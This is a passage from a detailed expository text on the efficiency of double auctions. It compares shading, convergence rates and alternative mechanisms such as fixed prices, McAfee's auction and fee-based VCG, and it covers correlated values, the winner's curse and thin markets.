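After the auction, anyone who knows the equilibrium can divide this buyer's bid of 0.45 by three quarters to find that the buyer's value is 0.6. The buyer and the 0.5 seller then know that they could still gain 0.1 by making the missed trade. Cramton objected in 1984 that an auction held only once assumes traders can commit not to reopen the market, even when they all know that gains remain. Satterthwaite and Williams accept that such a commitment may be hard to keep, but reply that in a large market the remaining gains are too small for this to matter much.

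### The average loss

The example loses an eighth of the possible gains, while the average loss for six traders with uniform values is 3.2%. In about three quarters of cases, shading does not change who trades. Satterthwaite and Williams calculated this average loss for markets of up to 24 traders and compared it with the loss under the optimal mechanism. The table also includes the bid of a buyer who values the unit at $60 when values run from $0 to $100.

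| Buyers (and sellers), m | Bid on a $60 value | Loss in the buyer's bid double auction | Loss under the optimal mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $40.00 | 7.4% | 5.6% |
| 3 | $45.00 | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| 4 | $48.00 | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| 6 | $51.43 | 0.75% | 0.69% |
| 8 | $53.33 | 0.42% | 0.39% |
| 10 | $54.55 | 0.26% | 0.25% |
| 12 | $55.38 | 0.18% | 0.17% |

With two buyers and two sellers, the auction loses about a third more than the optimal mechanism, and with twelve of each, about a twentieth more.

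The two losses are so close because shading has almost the same effect as the optimal wedge. The clearing price is near 1/2, and a buyer who bids 1/2 has a value of 1/2 + 1/(2m). Buyers near the margin therefore trade only if their values exceed the marginal seller's by about 1/(2m), which is also roughly the size of the optimal wedge in a large market. Buyers create this wedge in the auction by trying to get a better price, so no designer has to calculate it, but each buyer still needs to know the distributions to choose a bid.

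Other distributions show the same pattern. Satterthwaite and colleagues computed equilibria for values normally distributed around a level that traders do not know in advance. In these equilibria, buyers bid below their value by the same amount, whatever that value is. This reduction is 0.69 standard deviations with two buyers and two sellers, 0.34 with four of each, 0.16 with eight and 0.08 with sixteen. The share of gains lost falls from about 8% to 1.6%, 0.3% and 0.07%. Each doubling of the market roughly halves the reduction and cuts the loss to about a quarter or less.

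### When both sides can influence the price

The buyer's bid double auction belongs to a family called k-double auctions. Write s₍ₘ₎ and s₍ₘ₊₁₎ for the mth and (m+1)th lowest reports. The price in a k-double auction is

p = (1 − k) s₍ₘ₎ + k s₍ₘ₊₁₎,

where k is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Setting k to 1 gives the buyer's bid double auction. Setting it to 0 gives the mirror image, in which buyers are honest and sellers ask for more than their values. Setting it to 1/2 puts the price in the middle of the market-clearing range, as in the split-the-difference sale of the piano.

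If k is strictly between 0 and 1, traders on both sides can influence the price at which they trade, so buyers bid below their values and sellers ask for more than theirs. A buyer who sets the upper end of the range and raises its bid by δ now pays only kδ more. Fudenberg, Mobius and Szeidl (2004), in *Existence of Equilibrium in Large Double Auctions*, give the resulting condition for the best bid, which in the notation used above is

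(v − b) g(b) = k M(b).

In the simplified case where opponents are honest and all values come from one distribution, a buyer bids b, which is kF(b)/(m f(b)) below its true value. Similarly, a seller offers a, which is (1 − k)(1 − F(a))/(m f(a)) above its true value. In a large market, about half of all values lie below the clearing price, so F is close to 1/2 at that price and the two misreports add up to about 1/(2mf) for any k. Changing k therefore shifts misreporting from one side to the other but hardly changes the wedge between the marginal buyer and the marginal seller.

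The equilibrium is much harder to analyse when both sides misreport. The proof for the buyer's bid auction relies on sellers being honest, because this fixes the density of offers around any bid. When k is strictly between 0 and 1, that density depends on the sellers' strategy, which depends on the buyers'. In 1989 Satterthwaite and Williams could prove the 1/m rate only for k = 0 and k = 1, though numerical solutions suggested that it held for every k.

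Rustichini and colleagues proved this five years later. In any symmetric equilibrium where reports rise with the trader's value, each trader misreports by at most O(1/m), and relative inefficiency is at most O(1/m²). Symmetric means that all buyers follow one strategy and all sellers another. Values are private and independent, as before.

The result covers every equilibrium of this kind, which matters because a double auction can have many. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction*, prove that with one buyer and one seller, many equilibria exist for a class of beliefs the traders might hold about each other. Leininger, Linhart and Radner found equilibria of the split-the-difference sale in which reports move in steps, so that traders with a range of values submit the same number.

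Competition rules out such steps once there are at least two traders on each side. Suppose every buyer with a value between 0.5 and 0.6 bids 0.45. Sometimes several of them will tie at the price and have to draw lots for too few units. A buyer who bids slightly more than 0.45 wins for certain in those cases and pays almost nothing extra, so bidding exactly 0.45 cannot be the best choice. A larger market may still have several equilibria, but all those Rustichini and colleagues cover are within O(1/m) of honest reporting, so which one the traders play matters less as the market grows.

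The auction also stays close to the optimal mechanism for values of k between 0 and 1. In *The Optimality of a Simple Market Mechanism*, Satterthwaite and Williams compare the two for various distributions, with two, four and eight traders on each side. Even in these small markets, the auction's loss is at most slightly larger than the optimal mechanism's.

### From a small misreport to a much smaller loss

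If traders misreport by an amount of order 1/m, the share of gains lost is of smaller order than 1/m, because misreporting prevents only a few trades and those trades are worth little. Satterthwaite and colleagues make this argument for the buyer's bid auction, adapting a proof by Rustichini and colleagues.

Suppose that sellers report their values honestly and no buyer shades its bid by more than K/m, for some constant K. Consider a buyer with value v and a seller with a lower value c who should both trade but do not. The buyer misses out only if its bid is at most the price, and the seller only if c is at least the price, so the bid is at most c. The bid is also at least v − K/m, so the value of the lost trade, v − c, is at most K/m. If sellers also exaggerate by up to K/m, the limit is 2K/m.

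The expected number of lost trades stays bounded as the market grows. Since no bid is more than K/m too low, the price is at most K/m below what it would be with honest reports. A buyer who wrongly misses out therefore has a value at most K/m above the honest price. As m grows, this range narrows in proportion to 1/m, while the number of values in any fixed range grows in proportion to m, so the expected number of buyers in the narrowing range stays below a constant. Samples with an unusually high honest price require a separate step. The market could lose up to m trades in such a sample, but the probability of one falls exponentially with m, so these samples add less than one lost trade on average.

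The number of lost trades is bounded and each is worth at most K/m, so the total loss is O(1/m). The efficient gains are at least m times what one isolated pair could expect, because the traders could split into m pairs. The share of the efficient gains that is lost is therefore O(1/m²).

In the uniform equilibrium of the buyer's bid auction, the average number of lost trades is 0.25 with one buyer and one seller and 0.26 with two or three traders on each side. It approaches 0.25 again in a large market, as it does under the optimal mechanism. The average value of a lost trade falls from 0.17 with one trader on each side to 0.08 with three and 0.02 with twelve.

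### Unequal numbers of buyers and sellers

Williams (1991), in *Existence and Convergence of Equilibria in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction*, extends the bound on shading to markets with q buyers and n sellers. The price is now the (q+1)th lowest report. The function κ is the same as before, but the smaller of the two numbers takes the place of m:

v − B(v) ≤ κ(v) / min(n, q).

The guarantee improves only when the smaller side of the market grows, so a market with five sellers and five hundred buyers has the same guarantee as one with five of each.

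Actual shading can be much lower than this limit. With uniform values, the argument for equal numbers of buyers and sellers still works if m is replaced by q, the number of buyers, so each buyer bids q/(q+1) of its value however many sellers there are. When nine buyers face one seller, the highest bidder pays its own bid if that bid exceeds the seller's offer. Competition leads the buyers to bid nine tenths of their values, although the limit is no tighter than it would be with one buyer and one seller.

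With two buyers and 98 sellers, each buyer bids only two thirds of its value. This rarely prevents a trade, because the price is the third-lowest of 100 reports, or about 0.03 on average, and nearly every bid is higher than that. A large misreport does little harm if the report is far from the price.

### Whether an equilibrium exists

Satterthwaite and Williams's theorem describes what any equilibrium must look like, but it does not show that one exists. Outside special cases such as uniform values, there might have been no equilibria for it to describe. Williams proved that equilibria exist in the buyer's bid auction for generic distributions, meaning all but exceptional ones.

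Rustichini and colleagues also did not prove that their equilibria exist for other values of k. Fudenberg and colleagues later showed that such equilibria exist in any sufficiently large market, as long as neither buyers nor sellers become a vanishing share of the traders. In the equilibrium they find, each report differs from the trader's true value by an amount of order 1/N, where N is the total number of traders.

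Ties are one of the main obstacles to proving that an equilibrium exists. When bids can tie, a trader may want to bid just above 0.45, for example, but there is no smallest number above 0.45, so the trader has no best bid. Fudenberg and colleagues first add a small random disturbance to the price, which smooths out the jumps in a trader's payoff at ties. They show that in a large market, the best reply to nearly honest bids is also nearly honest and rises with the trader's value. The disturbed auction therefore has an equilibrium. They then shrink the disturbance to zero and show that an equilibrium remains.

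### The equilibrium without trade

The auction also has an equilibrium in which nobody trades, however large the market is. If values lie between 0 and 1, every buyer in this equilibrium bids 0 and every seller offers 1. No trader can gain by changing strategy alone, because no seller will accept less than 1 and no buyer will pay more than 0. The traders therefore miss all the possible gains from trade.

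The convergence results do not cover this equilibrium. In the buyer's bid auction, Satterthwaite and Williams exclude it by assuming that sellers use their dominant strategy of honest reporting. Rustichini and colleagues consider only reports that rise with the trader's value, whereas in this equilibrium every buyer submits the same bid and every seller the same offer.

This equilibrium can reasonably be set aside, at least in the buyer's bid auction, because even a small doubt about whether every buyer will bid 0 makes an honest offer strictly better for a seller. A seller with a value of 0.4 gains nothing by offering 1 instead of 0.4, and loses a profitable sale if some buyer bids 0.7. Fudenberg and colleagues build a similar doubt into their proof for general k. They add a small probability that the price is a random number unrelated to the reports, so that traders who would otherwise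 be indifferent report their true values.

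## How fast different trading rules become efficient

Traders misreport in a double auction because their reports can move the price. An organiser can remove this incentive by fixing the price before anyone reports. With one buyer, one seller and uniform values between 0 and 1, a fixed price of 1/2 loses 25% of the efficient gains, the same as the buyer's bid double auction. With twelve buyers and twelve sellers, the double auction loses only 0.18%, but the fixed price loses 12.6%. Traders' reports provide more information about what the price should be as the market grows, and a fixed price does not use it.

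### A price fixed in advance

Under a fixed price, each trader says only whether they are willing to trade at that price. If one side has more willing traders than the other, a lottery decides which of them trade, a method economists call random rationing. Honesty is a dominant strategy because no answer can change the price. Hagerty and Rogerson (1987) show in *Robust Trading Mechanisms* that, for one buyer and one seller, posted prices are essentially the only mechanisms with this property if outside subsidies are ruled out.

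The organiser cannot avoid the lottery by asking for more information. If the units went to the buyers who claimed the highest values, every willing buyer would exaggerate, because a higher claim would not raise the price.

With uniform values and a price of 1/2, each trader is willing to trade with probability 1/2, so on average m/2 buyers and m/2 sellers are willing. Each number varies like the number of heads in m fair coin tosses. Let P be the probability that the two numbers are equal, which is also the probability of exactly m heads in 2m tosses. The average difference between the two numbers is mP. In a large market P is close to 1/√(πm), so this difference is about 0.56√m.

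The smaller number limits how many trades take place, so the average is m/2 − mP/2. Willing buyers have an average value of 3/4 and willing sellers an average of 1/4. The lottery does not change these averages, so a trade produces 1/2 on average:

expected gain = (m/4)(1 − P).

Dividing this by the efficient gain, m²/(2(2m + 1)), gives

relative inefficiency = 1 − (1 + 1/(2m))(1 − P).

P is 1/2 for a single pair and 0.161 for twelve traders on each side, so the losses are 25% and 12.6%. In a large market the loss is about 0.56/√m. Rustichini and colleagues also put the rate for fixed prices at 1/√m, so halving the loss takes about four times as many traders.

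The total loss grows with the market, from 0.04 for a single pair to 0.36 for twelve traders on each side. Tatur (2001), in *Asymptotically Optimal Market Mechanisms*, notes that it grows without limit, in proportion to √m. If ten more buyers than sellers are willing to trade, ten buyers chosen at random cannot, and each would have gained 1/4 on average. In an efficient market the price would rise slightly, so only buyers with almost nothing to gain would miss out.

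If the organiser could see the traders' values and serve those with the most to gain first, the total loss would settle at about 1/8, because the price would still be slightly wrong. The relative inefficiency would be about 1/(2m). The lottery slows the rate from 1/m to 1/√m, and the fixed price explains why even 1/m is slower than the double auction's 1/m².

The organiser also needs to know the distributions to choose the right price. At a price of 0.6, only 40% of buyers would be willing to trade, and the market would lose about a fifth of its possible gains however large it became.

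### McAfee's auction

*A dominant strategy double auction* (McAfee, 1992) introduced a mechanism that sets the price from the traders' reports while keeping honest reporting a dominant strategy. The auctioneer ranks bids from highest to lowest and offers from lowest to highest, then pairs them in order. Suppose the first k pairs could gain from trading and the next pair could not. The auctioneer calculates a trial price halfway between the bid and the offer in pair k + 1. If both traders in pair k would accept this price, the first k pairs all trade at it. Otherwise pair k drops out, the other k − 1 buyers pay pair k's bid, and the other k − 1 sellers receive pair k's offer. Economists call this a trade-reduction or dual-price mechanism.

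In both cases, the prices come from traders who do not trade themselves, so a trader cannot get a better price by misreporting.

In the earlier example, the buyers have values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and the sellers have values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The first two pairs can gain from trading. The trial price is halfway between 0.3 and 0.8, or 0.55, which both the 0.6 buyer and the 0.5 seller would accept. Both trades take place, whereas the second did not in the buyer's bid double auction.

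If the third buyer's value rises to 0.45, efficiency still requires the same two trades, but the trial price rises to 0.625. This is too high for the 0.6 buyer, so the second pair drops out. The 0.9 buyer pays 0.6, the 0.2 seller receives 0.5, and the market maker, who runs the auction, keeps the difference of 0.1. Of the efficient gain of 0.8, the traders get 0.6, the market maker gets 0.1, and the other 0.1 is lost because the second pair does not trade. The 0.6 buyer could still trade by bidding 0.7, but it would then pay 0.625 for a unit worth 0.6 to it.

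The auction loses at most one trade, always the least valuable of the worthwhile ones. With uniformly distributed values, a large market loses this trade about half the time. The market-clearing price lies in a gap between two neighbouring values. A quarter of the time, the value above the gap belongs to a seller and the value below it to a buyer. These two form pair k + 1, so the trial price is the midpoint of the gap and always works. In the other three quarters of cases, the trial price fails about two times in three, so the overall failure rate is about 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2.

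When a pair drops out, the lost trade is worth about 1/m on average. The total loss is therefore about 1/(2m), and the relative inefficiency is about 2/m². This is eight times the optimal mechanism's loss, but it falls at the same rate. The table compares the fixed price with McAfee's auction, using figures reprinted in *The Modified Vickrey Double Auction* (Yoon, 2001). The last column uses the estimate 1/(4m²) for markets with 25 or more traders on each side.

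| Buyers (and sellers), m | Loss under a fixed price of 1/2 | Loss in McAfee's auction | Loss under the optimal mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.9% | 17.7% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 7.6% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 13.5% | 1.6% | 0.25% |
| 25 | 9.5% | 0.30% | 0.04% |
| 50 | 7.0% | 0.076% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 5.2% | 0.019% | 0.0025% |

For a single pair, McAfee's auction has no pair k + 1, so the auctioneer uses the lowest and highest possible values instead, which fixes the price at 1/2.

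### The market maker's share

The figures for McAfee's auction measure only the gains lost when trades don't happen. They count the market maker's income as a gain, so the traders themselves do noticeably worse than the figures suggest. In a large market with uniform values, a pair drops out half of the time, and the market maker then earns about 1/m on each of about m/2 trades. The market maker's average income is therefore about 1/4, whatever the size of the market. The efficient gain is about m/4, so the market maker takes about 1/m of it. With 100 buyers and 100 sellers, lost trades reduce the efficient gain by 0.019%, while the market maker takes about 1%.

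Rustichini and colleagues find that the inefficiency of a dual-price mechanism is O(1/m), whereas Yoon gives a rate of order 1/m² for McAfee's auction. Tatur also finds the faster rate, assuming that the traders receive equal shares of the market maker's expected income. The rates probably differ because Rustichini and colleagues count this income as a loss to the traders, which would make all three results consistent.

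Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann (2016), in *SBBA*, point out that the market maker sometimes gets almost all the gains from trade. Suppose three buyers have values of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88, and three sellers have values of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.95. The trial price of 0.915 is too high for the second buyer, so only one trade takes place. The buyer pays 0.89 and the seller receives 0.11, so each gains 0.01 and the market maker gains 0.78.

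Their alternative uses a single price, so all the money stays with the traders. If pair k + 1's offer is no higher than pair k's bid, all k pairs trade at that offer. Otherwise pair k's bid becomes the price, that buyer drops out, and a lottery removes one of the k sellers. Honest bidding is still a dominant strategy, but the lottery may remove a seller with a very low value. With uniform values, the average loss is about 1/8, or about 1/(2m) of the gains from trade. In a large market, the mechanism therefore loses more of the gains from trade than McAfee's auction, but leaves the traders with more. Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann (2017) extend this approach to traders who each trade several units, provided each additional unit is worth less to them than the last.

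### The fastest possible rate

Satterthwaite and Williams asked whether any mechanism could improve on the double auction's rate of 1/m². They adapted a method from computer science, where researchers often rank algorithms by their performance on the hardest problem of each size. For each m, they took a mechanism's largest relative inefficiency over a range of distributions of buyers' and sellers' values, then compared mechanisms by how quickly this worst-case loss shrinks as m grows. They called the k-double auction worst-case asymptotic optimal because no incentive compatible, voluntary mechanism that balances its budget on average has a worst-case loss that shrinks faster.

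The double auction's loss is at most C/m², where the constant C is the same for every distribution considered. These distributions include the uniform distribution, for which even the optimal mechanism loses about 1/(4m²), so no mechanism's worst-case loss over them can shrink faster than 1/m².

Comparing mechanisms on only one pair of distributions would favour a mechanism designed for that pair, which can fail under other distributions. For example, the optimal mechanism for a large market with uniform values uses a wedge of about 1/(2m). Suppose an organiser used this wedge, with the same payment rules, in a market where values were only half as dense around the clearing price. Neighbouring values there would be about 1/m apart, so the wedge would cover only half the cost of honest reporting. With about m/2 trades, the organiser would have to pay about 1/4 from outside the market.

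The double auction avoids this problem because its rules don't depend on the distributions. Traders still need some idea of the distributions to choose their best bids, but that knowledge matters less as the market grows.

*Optimality versus Practicality in Market Design* (Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis, 2014) makes a similar comparison for markets where traders' values are correlated. A designer can then achieve all the gains from trade, which is impossible with independent values. However, the mechanism that does this uses payments that depend on what traders believe about one another, may leave some traders with a loss, and may run a surplus or deficit. The buyer's bid double auction loses a small part of the gains but avoids all three problems.

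Worst-case optimality depends only on the rate at which inefficiency shrinks as the number of traders grows, so two mechanisms can both be worst-case optimal even if one is always several times as inefficient as the other.

### The least possible loss for a given budget

Tatur found both the size of the smallest possible loss and how fast it shrinks. Suppose a market must produce a fixed total surplus x for its organiser, where a negative x means an outside subsidy. As the market grows, m times the smallest possible total loss approaches a limit c(x), which is essentially a quadratic function of x. A double auction that charges the same fee on every completed trade achieves this limit, and the size of the fee determines the organiser's surplus.

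With uniform values, the function follows from the effect of the wedge. Bidding in a double auction already creates a wedge of about 1/(2m). A fee of r on about m/2 trades raises x = rm/2, so r = 2x/m. Adding the fee to the existing wedge gives

w = 1/(2m) + 2x/m = (1 + 4x)/(2m).

A wedge of w causes a total loss of about mw²/4, so

c(x) = (1 + 4x)²/16.

With no surplus or subsidy, c is 1/16, the same as under the optimal mechanism. A subsidy of 1/4 reduces c to zero, because the organiser then pays the traders about 1/(2m) for each trade, which cancels the wedge that their bidding creates. A larger subsidy cannot reduce the loss further. Raising a surplus of 1/4 instead quadruples the loss compared with having no surplus or subsidy.

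This surplus equals the market maker's average income in McAfee's auction, whose total loss is about 1/(2m). A fixed fee raises as much money with a loss of only 1/(4m). Half of McAfee's loss is therefore unavoidable for a market that pays its organiser this much, and the other half comes from how the auction chooses which trades to drop.

Tatur's earlier paper adds the fee to VCG payments. The fee acts as the wedge, and honesty remains a dominant strategy. To set a fee that breaks even on average, the organiser needs a good estimate of how dense values are around the clearing price, but not of the rest of the distributions. If the organiser rearranged the payments so that they balanced every time, honesty would no longer be a dominant strategy.

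No mechanism can do much better in a large market, because excluding traders whose values are far from the clearing price would waste large gains. A designer can only choose how to treat traders close to the price, by setting how much more a buyer must value a unit than the seller does. Tatur tested this approximation on a market with four buyers and two sellers. Sellers' values ranged from $0 to $100 and buyers' values from $0 to $120, both with bell-shaped distributions. The approximation predicted that the best unsubsidised mechanism would lose $1.50, or 2.3% of the efficient gains. The computed loss was about $1.30, or 2.0%.

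Tatur also found that, in a large enough market, a government should not use taxes to pay for fully efficient trade if collecting a dollar costs society more than a dollar. With uniform values and ten traders on each side, a subsidy of 0.238 raises the gains by only about 0.006 compared with the optimal unsubsidised mechanism. The subsidy is worthwhile only if raising each dollar wastes less than about 2.5 cents.

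Yoon studied covering the deficit under VCG payments by instead charging traders an entry fee before the auction. Traders pay the fee even if they don't trade, so some with little to gain stay away. With uniform values, this loses 1.1% of the efficient gains with ten traders on each side and 0.029% with a hundred. The loss with a hundred is slightly larger than in McAfee's auction and more than ten times the optimal loss.

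In some small markets, however, an entry fee can cover the deficit that full efficiency creates. Yoon's example has five sellers with values between 0 and 1, and two buyers whose values are never below 0.5. Even a buyer with a value of 0.5 expects to gain by entering, so the organiser can charge enough to cover the deficit without keeping anyone out.

### Fees and honest bidding

Some market fees change how traders bid. Jantschgi, Nax and colleagues (2022), in *Double Auctions and Transaction Costs*, call a fee homogeneous if, in a large market, traders have almost no influence on the amount they pay when they trade. Fixed fees and percentages of the price are homogeneous. A spread fee is heterogeneous because it is a percentage of the difference between the trader's own bid or offer and the market price.

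Under homogeneous fees, traders in a large double auction still bid almost honestly after taking the fee into account. If a buyer values a unit at $110 and pays a 10% fee on the price, it should bid at most $100. The fee still prevents some trades. In one example, traders' values are uniform between 1 and 2, and the market is so large that nobody can influence the price. A fee of 10% of the price on each side reduces the number of trades by 30% and the gains from trade by 9%. This loss doesn't disappear as the market grows, unlike the loss from Tatur's fee, which shrinks in proportion to 1/m.

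With a spread fee, traders try to guess the price. If the price in the same market is 1.5, a buyer with a value of 1.9 who bids honestly pays a 50% spread fee of 0.2, but could avoid it by bidding 1.5. If everyone knows the price, all the worthwhile trades can still take place. But if all the buyers are sure the price will be 1.49 and all the sellers are sure it will be 1.51, buyers bid at most 1.49, sellers ask at least 1.51, and nobody trades. Jantschgi and colleagues find that lowering the fee does not remove this danger, because even a tiny spread fee gives traders who are certain of the price a reason to bid or ask exactly that price.

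The table compares the main rules with no added charges except the fee that covers the VCG deficit. The rates are for relative inefficiency.

| Rule | What the organiser must know besides the reports | Incentives | Budget | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | The expected clearing price | Honesty is dominant | Always balances | 1/√m |
| McAfee's auction | Nothing | Honesty is dominant | Never a deficit, sometimes a surplus for the market maker | 1/m² for lost trades, 1/m for the traders' own gains |
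| Single-price version by Segal-Halevi and colleagues | Nothing | Honesty is dominant | Always balances | 1/m |
| k-double auction | Nothing | Traders misreport by at most O(1/m) | Always balances | 1/m² |
| VCG payments with a fixed fee | The number of traders and the density of values near the clearing price | Honesty is dominant | Balances on average | 1/m², with the smallest possible loss in a large market |
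| Optimal mechanism | The number of traders and the full distributions | Honesty is an equilibrium | Can always balance | 1/m², with the smallest possible loss at every size |

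## What happens when the model's assumptions are relaxed or tested

Economists first proved the 1/m² rate for traders who draw their values independently, know exactly what a unit is worth to them, meet in a single market and play an equilibrium. Few real markets fit this description. When mortgage rates fall, for example, most house buyers become willing to pay more at the same time, so their values are correlated. Many are also unsure what a particular house is worth to them.

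### Correlated values and unlike traders

Cripps and Swinkels (2006), in *Efficiency of large double auctions*, drop both independence and symmetry. Values are still private, but they may be correlated, and each trader may draw from a different distribution. Traders may own or want several units, and the number of traders may be random. Cripps and Swinkels assume only what they call "a little independence". They prove that, apart from trivial equilibria such as the one without trade, every equilibrium becomes efficient as the number of traders n grows. For any α above 0, the inefficiency disappears at the rate 1/n^(2−α).

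This is almost the quadratic rate. With α = 0.1, doubling the number of traders cuts the bound on the loss to 27% of its previous size, instead of 25%.

An extreme case shows why traders' values need some independence. Suppose every buyer values a unit at $70 and every seller at $40. Any price between $40 and $70 clears the market, whether there is one trader on each side or a thousand, so adding traders doesn't narrow the range they can bargain over. In the original model, the range narrows because each new trader has a value that may fall between the existing ones. Correlated values can still narrow the range if each one varies partly independently of the others.

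Satterthwaite and colleagues object that Cripps and Swinkels give no examples of equilibria, so their theorem does not show how many traders are needed for the rate to appear. Satterthwaite and colleagues answer this for one kind of correlation, using a model in which each trader's value is the sum of a common level and a personal component that is independent of the others'. Traders know nothing about the common level beforehand, so each can judge it only from its own value. A stock exchange faces a similar problem when it has to find a price after a trading halt.

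For private values of this kind, shading is provably O(1/m) and the relative inefficiency O(1/m²), provided that the distribution's lower tail is not too fat. Computed losses for normally distributed values already fall this fast in markets with as few as two traders on each side.

### Traders who are unsure of their own values

Suppose that a trader has only a noisy signal of its value, such as a surveyor's estimate. The other traders' signals would help it judge what a unit is worth, so values are interdependent rather than private.

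Traders then have a second reason not to report what they believe. A buyer who outbids most of the market has probably received too high a signal, and will tend to overpay if they bid as though it were right. This is called the winner's curse. Sellers face the reverse problem, because those who sell have probably underestimated what they are giving up.

Satterthwaite and colleagues computed equilibria of the buyer's bid double auction for the case where the noise in each signal is as large as the personal component of the value. They separated the shading that protects a buyer against the winner's curse from the strategic shading meant to lower the price. The table gives the strategic shading in standard deviations of the personal component. The last column compares the traders' gains in this equilibrium with what they could have gained if they had known their values exactly.

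| Buyers (and sellers), m | Strategic shading | Loss from strategic shading | Loss compared with known values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.93 | 23.9% | 46% |
| 4 | 0.49 | 5.9% | 33% |
| 8 | 0.23 | 1.3% | 30% |
| 16 | 0.11 | 0.4% | 30% |

The loss from strategic shading falls to about a quarter with each doubling of the number of traders, as it does with private values. With two traders on each side, though, the loss is three times higher than the about 8% lost when traders know their values.

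The total loss, in contrast, levels off at about 29%, because adding traders removes only the part caused by bargaining. In this example half of the variation in signals is noise, so units often go to traders who only appear to value them most. Ranking traders by their signals achieves 1/√2, or about 71%, of the possible gains. No trading rule can recover the rest, because nobody in the market has the necessary information.

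Interdependence also changes the effect of adding traders to one side only. With four sellers, buyers bid 0.84 standard deviations below their signals when there are two buyers, 0.70 when there are four, 0.74 when there are eight and 0.89 when there are sixteen. At first, adding buyers gives each one less influence on the price, so they shade their bids less. But a buyer who wins one of four units against fifteen rivals has more reason to suspect that its signal is too high than one who had a single rival, and with enough buyers this effect outweighs the first. With two buyers and sixteen sellers, buyers bid slightly above their signals. The price is then usually close to the lowest reports, so a buyer whose bid only just matches it has probably received a signal that is too low.

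The winner's curse becomes severe when traders have little to gain from one another. Suppose that four buyers and four sellers have personal components with a sixteenth of the variance of the noise. Buyers then bid 2.64 standard deviations of the noise below their signals, and sellers ask 2.33 above theirs. If the personal component disappears, a unit is worth the same to everyone, so there is nothing to gain from trade and trade stops. The closer a market is to this case, the more traders it needs before the large-market results describe it well.

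The evidence that inefficiency vanishes is weaker for interdependent values than for private ones. Reny and Perry proved in 2006 that a sufficiently large double auction has a nearly efficient equilibrium, but they did not establish how fast the loss falls. The 1/m² rate for interdependent values rests on computed examples. Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis prove in *Price Discovery* (2018) that strategic shading is O(1/m) if suitable equilibria exist. They could not prove that the bids themselves approach their large-market level at this rate, because a bid also depends on what the trader infers from the price. The version they published in 2022 covers only correlated private values.

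*Double auction with interdependent values* describes the first double auction mechanism for interdependent values to combine three properties. It never runs a deficit, and it approaches efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. If the other traders report honestly, honest reporting is also a best choice for each trader, even one who learns the others' information.

### How well the price reflects the common level

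Traders outside the market may also want to know the common level, and the auction's price gives them an estimate of it. Satterthwaite and colleagues compare this price with the rational expectations price, which would clear an infinitely large market whose traders could all infer the common level from it. With private values and sixteen traders on each side, the two prices differ by an average of 0.18 standard deviations, and the difference would be almost exactly as large if nobody shaded their bids.

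Most of the error in the price comes from chance, because sixteen buyers and sixteen sellers are an imperfect sample of all the people who might have traded. This error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, while the effect of shading on the price shrinks in proportion to 1/m. With four times as many traders, the loss from shading falls to about a sixteenth, but the price becomes only about twice as accurate. No other mechanism could improve on the 1/√m rate, since any estimate from a finite sample has this error.

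### Small markets without a symmetric equilibrium

All these rates apply to equilibria in which all buyers share one strategy and all sellers share another. Some small markets have no such equilibrium. Satterthwaite and colleagues give an example with three buyers and two sellers whose private values fall into two clusters, one well above the common level and one well below it.

In an equilibrium of the usual form, buyers would have to shade their bids by 0.93. But when the other two buyers do this, the third does better by shading by 1.80. This buyer cannot tell whether it belongs to the high cluster or the low one. If it is in the high cluster, many of the other reports are far below its value, so it can bid much less and still beat them. The savings in those cases outweigh the trades it loses in others.

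Adding one buyer and one seller restores the equilibrium. With more reports, the report a buyer has to beat is less likely to lie in an outlying cluster and more likely to be near the middle of the market, so bidding very low becomes too risky.

Fat tails cause a similar problem with one buyer and one seller. The Cauchy distribution produces extreme values so often that it has no average. Satterthwaite and colleagues show that a buyer facing one seller with such values has no best bid, because lowering the bid always saves more than it risks in lost trades. In their computations with at least two traders on each side, equilibria exist again and the losses fall at the usual rates, although the Cauchy distribution violates the condition their theorems require.

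### Many goods and thin markets

In every version of the model, m is the number of traders who deal in the same good. An economy with many traders can therefore still lose much of its gains from trade if those traders are spread over many specialised goods.

When 1,000 buyers and 1,000 sellers with uniformly distributed values all trade one good in a buyer's bid double auction, they lose about a quarter of a trade on average and 0.000025% of their possible gains. If they divide evenly among 100 goods, each with its own auction, each market has ten traders on each side and still loses about a quarter of a trade, so they lose 25 trades in total and 0.26% of the gains. With 500 goods and two traders on each side of each market, they lose about 130 trades and 7.4% of the gains. With 1,000 goods, each buyer faces a single seller, and they lose 250 trades and 25% of the gains.

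The number of failed trades depends almost entirely on how many separate markets there are, and each failed trade loses more value in a thin market. Commodity exchanges reduce the problem by defining standard grades, so that growers with slightly different wheat can sell in the same market. Buyers give up some choice in return for more competition.

Splitting a market over time also increases the share of gains lost. Suppose 100 buyers and 100 sellers arrive during a day. One auction at the end of the day would lose about 0.0025% of the possible gains from trade. Ten auctions with ten traders on each side would each lose 0.26%, if nobody carried an order over to the next. However, traders wait longer with a single daily auction.

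Kong used an estimated model of a working exchange to simulate periodically clearing all orders at a uniform price. In the simulations, the existing exchange produces substantially lower gains from trade than periodic clearing, and droughts widen the gap per unit traded. Kong considers three explanations: frictions that limit the volume of trade, price shading, and the dispersion of trades over time.

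### Trading without a central market

Many goods have no central market. Buyers and sellers meet in small groups, bargain, and look for someone else if they fail to agree. Each negotiation has only a few participants, however many people are looking for a partner, so one might expect the large losses of small markets to persist.

Satterthwaite and Shneyerov (2008) show that these losses can disappear too. In their model, new buyers and sellers with independent private values continually enter a large market. In each round, every buyer meets one seller, while a seller may meet several buyers, one or none. Each seller sets a secret minimum price and sells to the highest bidder above it at the price that buyer bid. Those who don't trade go on to the next round, except for some who drop out at random. As the rounds become shorter, fewer traders drop out between them, and the outcome approaches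 that of a perfectly competitive market. In a related 2007 model by Satterthwaite and Shneyerov, traders pay a cost to take part instead of dropping out at random.

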